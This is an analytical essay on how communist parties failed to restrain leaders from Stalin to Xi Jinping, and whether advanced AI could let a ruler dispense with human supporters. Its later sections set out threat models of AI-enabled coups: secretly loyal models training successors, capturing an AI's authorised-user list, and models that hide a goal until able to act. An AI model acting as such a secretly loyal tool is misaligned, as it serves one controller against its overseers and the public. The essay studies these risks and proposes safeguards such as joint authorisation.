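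Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study personalisation as a gradual process that affects democracies as well as dictatorships, because fixed labels hide it. China, for example, is still a one-party state, but in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, Knutsen says the party leadership has gradually lost power to Xi Jinping. A dataset that labels China simply as a party regime would miss this change in the autocracy with the most advanced AI.

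## How communist parties checked or failed to check their leaders

Formally, the leader of a communist party is subject to its institutions. A congress elects a Central Committee of up to a few hundred people, which elects a Politburo of one or two dozen and can dismiss the general secretary. The Soviet and Chinese parties had rules like these under Stalin and Mao as well as under their much milder successors, so the rules clearly weren't enough to bind a leader. The histories of both parties help show what else was needed.

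### How Stalin captured the Soviet party

Stalin took over the party largely through its own procedures. In 1922 its leaders made him general secretary, a post that let him assign officials to jobs. The provincial secretaries he appointed chose many of the delegates to party congresses, the delegates elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee kept Stalin in his post. The historian Robert Daniels called this a "circular flow of power".

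Stalin's rivals had an early warning and a chance to act on it. In January 1923 Lenin, already very ill, dictated a note urging the party to remove Stalin as general secretary. When senior members heard the note in May 1924, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev argued for keeping him because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky. By the end of 1927 Stalin had allied with Nikolai Bukharin and expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev from the party, and in 1929 he forced Bukharin out of the Politburo. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, members foresee who will be expelled next, but Zinoviev and Kamenev didn't foresee their own expulsion.

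By the late 1930s, serving on the Central Committee was dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev later told the party that Stalin's police had shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members elected in 1934. No party congress met between 1939 and 1952. The Politburo still approved decisions, but its approval meant very little. In March 1940 Stalin and three colleagues signed a proposal that led to the shooting of about 22,000 Polish prisoners, and a secretary noted in the margin that two others agreed.

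### What his colleagues undid

In the autumn of 1952, Stalin enlarged the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, to 25 members, probably so that he could replace his older colleagues. On 5 March 1953, about an hour before he died, the other leaders cut it to ten. Georgy Malenkov briefly held the top posts in both the party and the government, but within ten days the others made him give one up.

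On 27 March 1953 Stalin's successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million of the camps' 2.5 million prisoners, most of them serving short sentences for ordinary crimes. A week later *Pravda* reported that a group of doctors accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders were innocent, and that interrogators had used illegal methods to make them confess. The new leaders also cancelled several giant construction projects that relied on prison labour and pressed for an armistice in Korea, which came in July.

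These men had helped Stalin rule, and some had signed execution lists with him, so better character is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have disliked some of his policies for years without daring to object. This is strong evidence that one ruler can keep a policy going when hardly anyone else at the top wants it.

The amnesty's main sponsor was Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, whose record was as bad as anyone's. He became open to liberalisation very suddenly, as the political scientist Victor Shih (2023) notes in a review of Joseph Torigian's history of these power struggles, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. Beria needed support, and humane policies were a way to get it. But his reputation meant his colleagues couldn't trust him. In June, army officers led by Marshal Georgy Zhukov arrested him at a Presidium meeting, and a secret court had him shot in December.

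### Two attempts to remove Khrushchev

In June 1957 seven of the Presidium's eleven full members voted to remove Khrushchev as party leader. He replied that only the Central Committee could do that. Zhukov, the defence minister, sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and they backed Khrushchev. Khrushchev did not have the losers killed. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Malenkov went to run a power station in Kazakhstan. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, who had shown that the army could help settle a party dispute.

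The second attempt to remove Khrushchev, in October 1964, succeeded. He had angered officials by splitting the party's local branches into separate industrial and agricultural organisations, and he often humiliated and overruled colleagues. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies won over the head of the KGB, as the security police were now called, before acting openly. They then called Khrushchev back from holiday, criticised him for two days in the Presidium, and had the Central Committee accept his "request" to retire. They gave him a pension and a country house. The committee also resolved that nobody should again lead both the party and the government.

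Collective party rule has never worked much better than it did when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. They did so because of his bad policies and his rudeness, nobody was killed, and his successor was less erratic. But the conspirators needed the KGB. If its chief had been loyal to Khrushchev, they would probably have been in prison before the Presidium met.

### A few men choose a war

Soviet collective leadership made one of its worst foreign policy decisions in 1979, when it sent troops into Afghanistan. In March the Afghan communist government asked for Soviet troops to help put down a rebellion. The Politburo discussed the request over several days and refused, because its members foresaw that Soviet soldiers would have to fight the Afghan population. In December a much smaller group, led by Yuri Andropov of the KGB, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and foreign minister Andrei Gromyko,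 reversed the decision. Brezhnev was ill and tired easily. Alexei Kosygin, who had argued against intervention in the spring, was absent.

The record of the decision is a short handwritten note that refers to Afghanistan only as "A". Other Politburo members signed it, some well after the meeting. The chief of the general staff had objected, and Ustinov overruled him. The war lasted nine years and killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers and perhaps a million Afghans.

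The Politburo got the answer right in March, when everyone debated it, and wrong in December, when three ministers controlled the information and the rest just signed. This fits the earlier arithmetic on independent errors. But in the autumn one Afghan communist leader had another killed, and Moscow suspected the survivor of turning to the Americans, so a full debate in December might still have ended in an invasion. Even so, the chairman was sick and his colleagues left each policy to the minister in charge of it, so hardly anyone was in a position to stop an invasion.

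### Mao and the people who might have stopped him

In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a crash programme of collective farming and backyard steelmaking in China. It was already causing hunger when party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959, and Mao had started to moderate it. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter that praised the programme's achievements but criticised its waste and exaggerated harvest reports. Mao had the letter copied for everyone at the meeting. A week later he attacked the letter and said that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another army.

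Most of those present at the Lushan meeting knew Peng was largely right, but the Central Committee condemned him as the leader of an anti-party clique, and Lin Biao took over his ministry. A campaign against "right opportunists" then punished more than three million officials and party members. Local officials concluded that they should report good harvests whatever happened, and the state took grain based on those reports. Most of the famine's deaths came after the meeting.

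The 1959 Lushan Conference is a serious problem for the idea that a committee catches its leader's mistakes. The members had the information, one of them spoke up, and the rest punished him for it. Each could see the consequences of opposing Mao, and none could be sure that anyone would back them up.

Mao's colleagues eventually restrained him. By 1962 they had dismantled much of the Great Leap Forward, and Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, told 7,000 officials that the disaster was mostly man-made. Mao backed down and made a brief self-criticism. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, using students and workers to attack party officials, with the support of Lin Biao's army. In October 1968 a Central Committee meeting expelled Liu from the party "forever". Only 40 of the committee's 87 surviving full members attended, so the organisers had to promote ten alternates to make up a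 majority. One member, Chen Shaomin, refused to vote for the expulsion. Liu died in custody the next year.

Shih's book *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) explains that Mao replaced experienced officials who had wide networks with people who could not easily threaten him. Some had a stain on their political record that he could bring up whenever he liked, such as service in the 1930s under a commander who had split from him. Others were radicals who had risen very quickly and had few friends in the army or the ministries. In terms of the coalition model, Mao kept his own power far above the sum of everyone else's by choosing who held the other posts. These people could keep their jobs while he lived but could not defend themselves afterwards. In October 1976, four weeks after his death, the guard unit that protected the leadership arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and her three allies, together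 known as the Gang of Four. A general friendly to them commanded the Nanjing Military Region, but he was nearly a thousand kilometres away.

### The rules adopted after Mao

In a speech in August 1980, Deng Xiaoping, who had twice lost his posts under Mao, argued that good systems can restrain bad people, while bad systems can stop good people from doing good and even lead them to do wrong. He gave Mao as an example.

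The party then banned personality cults, replaced the post of chairman with that of a general secretary who convenes the Politburo, and made officials retire at fixed ages. The 1982 state constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. In the 2000s, a convention developed that leaders aged 68 or over at a party congress would step down from the top bodies.

However, no rule limited the terms of the party's general secretary or the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A Chinese leader usually holds both posts along with the presidency, which is the weakest of the three. Deng ruled mainly from the military commission and was never general secretary. In 1987 the Central Committee secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him.

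In 1989, Deng and the other party elders, who were retired or semi-retired veterans, had the final say. As protesters filled Tiananmen Square in May, the five members of the Politburo Standing Committee were divided over martial law, with two in favour, two opposed and one unwilling to commit himself. The general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, later wrote that they never held a formal vote. Deng decided to impose it, with the elders' support. One general refused to lead his troops into Beijing and went to prison, and the army found other commanders. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The elders then chose Jiang Zemin to replace Zhao, who spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

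In May 1989, China's formal leadership would have given a superintelligence no clear instruction. The person everyone actually obeyed was Deng Xiaoping, who was 84 and no longer sat on the Standing Committee. A superintelligence that also obeyed him would have been under his control.

### What decided these contests

According to the Wilson Center's *Book Talk*, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) describes the successions after Stalin and Mao as a politics of personal prestige, old antagonisms, backhanded manoeuvres and violence. Torigian rejects an older account in which collective leadership won and officials backed whoever offered them the best policies and guarantees. Deng did not defeat Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, by having better ideas, since Hua had also wanted to open up the economy. Hua was party chairman, premier and head of the military commission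 at the same time, but he lost every post to Deng, who had a far more distinguished record in the revolution.

Six of the contests described above can serve as a rough test:

| Contest | Who had armed support | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| Beria against his colleagues, 1953 | Beria had the security police, his colleagues the army | His colleagues |
| Presidium majority against Khrushchev, 1957 | Khrushchev | Khrushchev |
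| Peng against Mao, 1959 | Peng ran the defence ministry, but the generals backed Mao | Mao |
| Brezhnev's group against Khrushchev, 1964 | Brezhnev's group | Brezhnev's group |
| Hua against the Gang of Four, 1976 | Hua | Hua |
| Zhao against Deng, 1989 | Deng | Deng |

The side with stronger armed support won every time, as Torigian would expect. But the table somewhat overstates the importance of force, because plotters who can't get any troops usually give up before they start and so don't appear in it. Troops also have to decide whom to obey. Peng was the army's formal chief but could not have led it against Mao, which is evidence that prestige mattered. Votes seem to have mattered too, since in 1957 Khrushchev used the army's planes to fetch voters, which would otherwise have been pointless.

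Shih thinks the book is right about force but dismisses institutions too quickly. The contenders for power were always a few people from the very top of the party, and no county official ever tried to seize power in Beijing. Generals with hundreds of thousands of soldiers, such as Zhukov, never tried to take the top post, because both parties had thoroughly taught their officers that the party commands the military. He also points out that a rule can become harder to break when people have followed it for a long time, even if nobody enforces it.

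The two positions are mostly compatible. Party institutions decided who could compete and what a winner had to do to look legitimate, and they probably kept the army from taking over. But they did not reliably stop a leader who had the loyalty of the armed forces. This record gives little reason to expect a politburo to restrain whoever most directly commands an AI, which could matter more than an army.

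### Collective leaderships that did great harm

Susan Shirk's *Overreach* (2022) warns against treating collective leadership as the safe alternative to one-man rule. Shirk, a political scientist and former American diplomat, argues that China's turn toward repression at home and aggression abroad began under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012. Each of the nine men on the Standing Committee ran his own area of policy and left the others alone so that they would not interfere in his. The propaganda, police and military bureaucracies exaggerated the threats they were supposed to deal with, and got bigger budgets and more freedom to act. By 2011 the published budget for internal security exceeded the defence budget.

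This is the kind of vote-trading described earlier. Shirk expects overreach under Xi too, but because officials compete to please him and nobody tells him to stop. The harm so far looks greater under Xi. Since 2017 the authorities have held around a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang, and Hu's government did nothing on that scale. But Hu's government also lacked the surveillance technology to do so, which may explain part of the difference.

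Other collective leaderships have killed on a large scale. In Argentina the commanders of the army, navy and air force took power together in March 1976 and divided the government into thirds. Each service ran its own secret prisons. At the navy's mechanics school in Buenos Aires, officers held about 5,000 people and murdered most of them. An official commission later documented almost 9,000 disappearances across the country, and human rights groups estimate 30,000. The junta was able to replace its president in 1981, but no service had the authority or much wish to restrain the others, so joint rule led to three separate campaigns of murder. This roughly matches the earlier example of a committee that divides up the population.

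The Committee of Union and Progress, which ruled the Ottoman Empire from 1913, is closer to a ruling party. It had a central committee and several powerful leaders, none of whom could simply ignore the rest. In 1915 it organised the deportation and massacre of the empire's Armenians. Most estimates of the death toll are between 600,000 and 1.5 million. Historians disagree about how much the interior minister, Talaat Pasha, dominated his colleagues by then, but there is little sign that they held him back.

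In both countries the leaders broadly agreed on who the enemy was, so sharing power did little to protect the victims. We can't judge from these cases whether collective leaderships commit mass murder less often than dictators do, because the cases were chosen for involving mass murder. Weeks's finding that civilian machines start fewer wars is better evidence that they are somewhat safer on average.

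### Xi Jinping's rise

Xi became general secretary in November 2012 and took over the military commission the same day. His next steps resemble the series of small power grabs that Svolik describes. An anti-corruption campaign targeted Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the Standing Committee whom people had thought untouchable because of his rank. In 2016 the party named Xi its "core". In 2017 it wrote his "Thought" into its constitution and promoted no obvious successor. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

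The 2018 vote to abolish China's presidential term limits mattered more as a signal than as a legal change, because Xi could have stayed on as party and military chief without it. Ambitious officials learned from the vote that they could no longer count on him to step down after his second term.

At the party congress of October 2022, Xi took a third term as general secretary and filled the Standing Committee with allies. Two of its members, Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, retired at 67, a year before convention required it, while Xi stayed at 69. A few weeks later, protests against his zero-COVID policy broke out across China, and he abandoned it. ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023) argued that he could survive such errors because of the position he had built at the congress, a judgement that has held up well.

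*Coalitions of the Weak* offers an explanation for why so few people resisted Xi. After Mao, the elders competing for influence preferred to promote people who could not overshadow them, and Shih traces two generations of weak leaders to this habit. Xi's colleagues had good careers but few followers of their own. He also had advantages that they lacked, including a father who had fought beside Mao and an early job in the military commission's offices, so Torigian's emphasis on prestige and links to the army also helps explain why few resisted.

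### The purges of 2025 and 2026

The Central Military Commission that took office in 2022 had seven members, including Xi. By the end of 2023 he had removed a defence minister. In 2025 he removed Miao Hua, the head of political work in the armed forces, and He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli (CNA, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). Their formal removal in August left only Xi and one other member on the commission (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026).

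Zhang's fall is the most revealing because, if any officer had enough standing to organise the army against Xi, it was probably him. He was a veteran of China's war with Vietnam, his father had served with Xi's, and Xi had kept him on well past the normal retirement age. The official charge was serious violations of discipline and law, and *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions allegations of both disloyalty and corruption. Corruption is common enough in the Chinese army that the charge may be true without being the reason he was purged.

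The survivor of the purges is Zhang Shengmin, whose job is to enforce discipline in the military. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Mark Antonio Wright, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Zhang led the purges. When the Central Committee met in October, it added him to the Politburo, which had no military officers left.

The purges had also thinned the Central Committee. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that 162 full members attended, out of 205 elected in 2022. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) reports that the party had removed 37 full members and that nearly 20 more were absent, only three of them under announced investigation. Hu Zimo's *The Fifth Plenum* (2026) cites the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who found no lower turnout at any plenum with published figures since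 1968, when a plenum expelled Liu Shaoqi.

Xi's purges are still much smaller than the worst precedents. He has removed 18% of the full Central Committee members elected in 2022, whereas Stalin had 70% of the 1934 committee shot. Officials he removes usually go to prison, though some only lose their posts.

Observers disagree about whether the purges are a sign of Xi's strength. He destroyed his most senior general without visible resistance, which takes a great deal of power. But he had personally promoted several of the men he removed, so he either chose badly or has come to distrust people he once trusted. IANS's *Empty seats cast shadow over Chinese Communist Party's plenum* (2026) reports an argument from *The Diplomat* that he has made many enemies and may face a challenge. Enemies in prison can't do much, but officers who expect to be purged next have less to lose by acting against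 him, and Idi Amin was in roughly that position in 1971.

The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) notes that the purges have tightened Xi's control but left key commands vacant. He seems willing to accept a weaker military in exchange for loyalty, as models of dictators and their ministers predict.

### No heir before the 2027 congress

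The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) describes a fourth term as widely expected. The political scientist Wu Yu-shan, whose September lecture Newtalk covered in *習近平21大繼續連任* (2026), is certain that Xi will stay and sees no possible successor on the Standing Committee. Wu points out that Xi has exempted himself from the age and term conventions that his colleagues still follow, so each congress widens the gap in age and experience between him and them. One alternative Wu considers is a "Brezhnev model", named after the Soviet leader who grew old in office with his colleagues.

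The commentator Deng Yuwen expects Xi to test a pool of officials born between about 1967 and 1975 by moving them through important provinces. Newtalk's *分析：誰將接替習近平？* (2026) summarises the argument that naming a successor now would create a second centre of power far too early if Xi means to rule until about 2037. This is the crown-prince problem again. Choosing the heir is also difficult, because an official obedient enough to be safe may be too weak to govern, while a stronger one may drop Xi's policies.

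On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, notes that some observers had seen him as a possible successor to Xi, and argues that a dictator can't tolerate one. IANS's *Chinese President Xi Jinping's grip on power puts potential successors at risk* (2026) relays a comparison with heirs who fell under Stalin and Mao. Mao turned on two chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao.

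Chen's case is weaker evidence than it seems. If outsiders had ten favourites for the succession, and each had the same 18% chance of removal as other full members of the Central Committee, the chance of at least one being removed would be 86%, even if Xi ignored the succession entirely. Nobody outside the leadership knows why he chose to investigate Chen.

### Where China now sits on the scale

The eight facts in the personalism index give a rough way to place Xi's China. The judgements here are approximate, and the published index weights the facts instead of counting them:

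| Fact | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leader appoints people for personal loyalty | Yes, to a large extent |
| Leader founded a new support party | No |
| Leader controls appointments to the party executive | Apparently |
| Party executive only ratifies decisions | Probably |
| Leader personally controls the security apparatus | Apparently |
| Leader promotes loyal officers or forces others out | Yes |
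| Leader created a personal guard or paramilitary unit | No |
| Leader imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial | Yes |

The total is six out of eight, or three counting only the facts that are fairly clear to outsiders. Hu Jintao would have scored one or two. Stalin didn't found his party either, so not getting the point for founding a party doesn't suggest that a leader is restrained.

China is probably much closer to personalist dictatorship than to collective party rule, and has moved further that way since 2022. The party is still a huge organisation with its own habits, and the Central Committee could legally dismiss Xi, but it is unclear whether a group of his colleagues could get the guards and the army to go along. We can be fairly confident that Xi controls promotions and can remove any individual he chooses, but much less confident that he could stop a coalition from removing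 him after, say, a lost war.

Outsiders have a poor record of judging whether a communist party can check its leader. Torigian, quoted in New Books Network's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, warns that even party insiders struggle to understand elite politics in such regimes. In April 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues celebrated his seventieth birthday with medals and speeches about his greatness, while several of them were already discussing how to get rid of him. In Xi's case, the membership of the next military commission should be better evidence than any speech. If he fills it in 2027 with officers who have no following of their own, he will have removed the army as a check on his power, as Mao did with the party.

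## Whether AI frees a ruler from needing supporters

The soldiers and police who settled the power struggles in the Soviet and Chinese parties could have refused to take part, and occasionally one did. If a ruler could use AI in their place, he wouldn't have to win them over, and his colleagues would lose their main means of stopping him.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

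1. A ruler needs soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers.
2. These people can disobey, stall, strike or change sides, so the ruler has to keep enough of them content.
3. Advanced AI and robots could do their work and, if aligned with the ruler, would not refuse.
4. The ruler would then have no need to keep anyone content.

History supports the first two steps well. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But the KGB's own special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Its leaders held the top posts in the army and the security police but could not get their subordinates to act.

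Any general depends on his soldiers in the same way, so a ruler can stop needing the general without having an AI that is better at the general's job. If the ruler replaces the soldiers with drones he controls directly, the general no longer has troops he could withhold.

A ruler doesn't have to replace all of his soldiers to depend on them less. Suppose he orders ten army units to put down a protest and needs at least seven to obey. If each unit independently has a 60% chance of obeying, he succeeds 38% of the time. If he replaces five of the units with drones that always obey, he needs only two of the other five, and he succeeds 91% of the time. Real soldiers also watch what others do, and they have less reason to refuse if they expect the drones to win anyway.

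The third step is the speculative one. A superintelligence could do the thinking of every official in the country, but it would need machines to patrol the streets. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also calculates that by 2030 a leading AI project might be able to run enough copies of a human-level system to do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. These figures depend on AI becoming as efficient as the human brain and on robots becoming much more capable than they are now. A superintelligence would probably help with both.

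### Three ways to seize power with AI

The report with these estimates, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that would make coups easier.

AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever heads an institution. In one of the report's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The head of state could ask for this obedience without planning a coup, because obedient systems also make his ordinary work easier.

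An AI's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to the one after it, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

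The third danger is that a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else at designing weapons, hacking and planning. They might not need to win over much of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought's report is mostly about how someone could take power. For a ruling party, what happens afterwards matters more, and the report warns that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. Colleagues who helped a general secretary get sole command of a superintelligence could not bargain with him afterwards as Myerson's captains can with their leader, because he would not need their help in another battle.

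Forethought recommends that AI developers forbid their systems to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and adopt security that even their own executives can't bypass. It also wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. It recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

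These safeguards are meant for democracies, and several of them rely on courts or legislatures that can defy the government. The last one, limiting how much military AI any one person commands, doesn't rely on them, because party leaders might adopt it out of fear of each other. Forethought thinks even very powerful people have reason to accept such limits while they don't know who would win. That reason is much weaker in a party where everybody already knows who would win.

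### Losing leverage without a coup

A ruler could also stop needing people without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states and economies have served human interests fairly reliably only because they needed human participation. A government funded mainly by taxes on wages needs its people to work, which gives them some influence. The paper's executive summary points out that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

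Oil states are the closest existing comparison, because their rulers also get money without much help from the public. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969, but it had already been one for decades. Kuwait's ruling family spends generously on the country's citizens without giving them control of the government. Neither country shows what would happen if the state also stopped needing human soldiers and clerks.

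*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that competition will push institutions to replace people with AI, and that institutions that resist will lose to those that don't. Inside a party leadership, each minister could have a good reason to approve each step. The finance minister would welcome automated police because they cost less, and the police minister would welcome an automated tax office because it can't leak. After enough such decisions, neither minister has any staff left who could refuse an order on his behalf.

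The paper is mainly about the risk that humans in general will lose influence, whereas an aligned superintelligence still has a controller. For a dictatorship, the argument implies only that the controller would have no practical reason to treat people well. He might still do so, depending on his character.

### Which leader would get there first

Control of an AI consists of several powers, which different people in a party could hold. One person may be able to give the AI orders, while another can change whose orders it accepts, by retraining it or editing the list of authorised users. Someone else may command the guards at the data centres. The power to edit the list is the most important, because whoever has it can remove everyone else from the list. Editing it might look like a routine administrative job, as assigning officials to posts did when Stalin took over that work.

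A general secretary has the best starting position because he can openly demand access to the system and appoint the people who manage it. He may also need the least help from it. In the earlier example of three leaders with power 3, 4 and 5, the strongest could rule alone if the AI added just over 2 to his power, while the weakest would need it to add more than 6.

A security chief would have to work in secret, but he would see the system every day. He might choose its guards, vet its engineers and decide which warnings reach the general secretary. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) gives the example of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in June 2023, when Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was going on. A future ruler would rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds, and whoever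 runs it could delay its alerts by a few hours.

A leader's prestige with the troops has held back security chiefs and defence ministers from moving against him, and AI would also remove that obstacle. An AI that only checked credentials would have followed Peng Dehuai against Mao if Peng had held the right ones. That could matter a great deal to a leader who relies on his reputation.

A committee can prevent one member from taking control of the AI only by agreeing on rules before anyone has sole access. Agreement should be easiest early on, when none of the members can tell who would benefit. But at that stage the AI may look like ordinary government software, and a fight over who can edit its user list would seem like a waste of time. One member may already have sole access by the time the others realize the list is worth fighting over.

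In today's China, the general secretary seems by far the most likely person to take control, because Xi's purges have left few people who could insist on sharing it. The winner would be harder to predict in a party whose leaders can still dismiss one another.

### What AI has done for autocrats so far

The best statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three co-authors, compares Chinese government contracts with news reports of protests. After local unrest, the authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases then seemed to reduce protests. Fine weather normally brings more protesters onto the streets, but it did so less in places that had already bought more of the technology. Weather is useful for this test because it affects protests for reasons unrelated to how worried the police are.

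The firms that won these contracts went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the government. So in China, repression and innovation have helped each other, contrary to the common hope that an autocracy would have to loosen its control to stay at the technological frontier.

The study measures how well a government controls the public, but most dictators who lose office by force lose it to insiders. Facial recognition also doesn't replace the police, who could ignore it.

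AI can also help a ruler watch his own officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, observes that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians don't know what they think or do all day. Governments are now merging previously separate records about their staff, which makes disloyal officials easier to find and punish.

A Chinese system called Zero Trust did something similar for corruption. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments tolerated it at first, then began to shut it down in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The technology worked well enough to threaten these officials, but the state still needed them too much to ignore their objections.

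In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that errors put a lasting limit on AI repression. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can investigate everyone flagged and make a lot of enemies, or they can ignore most of the alerts. If the regime raises the threshold for an alert, it misses more of the real threats.

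Anastasopoulos and Lian seem to go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If the police followed up with an equally accurate second test that made independent mistakes, only about 100 innocent people would remain under suspicion, and after a third test only one. A superintelligence could perhaps study each of the 10,000 people more closely than any detective could. But it can't discover intentions that people haven't formed yet, and many people who join an uprising decide to on the day.

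False alarms protect senior officials much less than they protect the public. If one in ten officials is disloyal, about 92% of those flagged by a test with 99% accuracy will be disloyal, compared with about 0.1% of those flagged in the population of a million. Senior officials may be better at hiding their intentions, but a ruler willing to purge innocent colleagues can tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

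Iran shows that a government with AI surveillance can still need people to use force on its behalf. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the authorities installed AI cameras after the 2022 protests to catch women without headscarves. Women still defied the rule, and millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived because its forces and foreign militias fired on the crowds, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The cameras would not have kept the regime in power if enough of those men had refused to fire.

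Some governments want to go further. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said last year that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are politicians' plans and predictions, and automating administrative work such as visa processing does little to protect a ruler from his generals.

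### People are still needed during the transition

A ruler can't dismiss his army on the day a superintelligence starts working. People first have to build the robots, install them and hand over the weapons, and during that time the old coalition could stop him. Lian points out that regimes that use surveillance still rely on enforcers who can shirk or defect, and the same is true of a ruler during this transition.

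This is a good reason to think that supporters will have a chance to act, but they would have to act early. The example of the ten army units suggests that they would lose most of their leverage once the ruler had replaced half the units, long before the last human unit was gone.

The ruler's allies may also disagree about when the danger begins. A general whose troops are among the last to be automated stays important longer than his colleagues, and might even gain from their decline. The ruler can exploit this by first automating the units he trusts least and promising the others that their jobs are safe. As with the small power grabs that Svolik describes, his allies may let each step pass, because buying drones for a plausible military purpose is harder to recognize as a threat than dismissing a minister.

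The length of the transition also matters. If it takes twenty years, several politburos will have the chance to object. But it might take only a year or two, less time than Xi has spent purging one military commission, if a superintelligence can design and build its own robot factories.

### Engineers as a new elite

Even a fully automated state might need engineers to maintain the AI. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes sold the throne. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so they can decide what he sees and who appears on a list for arrest without anyone else in the palace noticing.

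The Russian government already seems to take technology workers seriously. When they began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it exempted their firms from taxes, subsidised their mortgages and let them defer military service. Gunitsky points out that it had to please the whole profession because it couldn't know which few engineers it would need. This fits selectorate theory, in which rulers must give more to supporters who are hard to replace.

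For most autocracies, the engineers would be foreigners. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's new data centre under American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who had replaced his officials with those models would have suddenly lost access to the models. A state that had built its own superintelligence would not depend on foreigners in this way, but it might still depend on private companies, which build the leading models in China.

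The argument about engineers works well for systems that need human maintenance. Gunitsky expects that need to last for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks AI will soon be fully autonomous. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than its engineers at maintaining and checking AI systems. The ruler could ask it whether any engineer had tampered with the data, and trust the answer if the superintelligence was aligned with him.

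The ruler would still have to depend, at least once, on the people who built his superintelligence to be sure it is loyal to him. If he can't tell whether it is loyal to him or to its chief engineer, he might keep many of his old supporters as a precaution. But if the engineer did take over, the country would have a new dictator rather than collective rule.

### Requiring several leaders to authorise the AI

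A party leadership that saw the danger could build a system that obeys only joint orders. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out a simple way to divide a secret key. If the key is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it, we choose a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and give each person one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. One point alone gives no information about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height.

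To require four people, the same method uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. Real systems use a version of this with very large numbers, and some can approve an order without putting the whole key together in one place. The technical part of joint control is therefore largely solved. The party could also let any one member pause the AI, but require four of seven to give it an order and six to change its rules.

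Joint authorisation would correct the main weakness of party institutions, their need for armed men to back them. An aligned superintelligence that ran the army and accepted only orders with four valid signatures would enforce the voting rule itself, so members wouldn't have to guess which side the troops would take.

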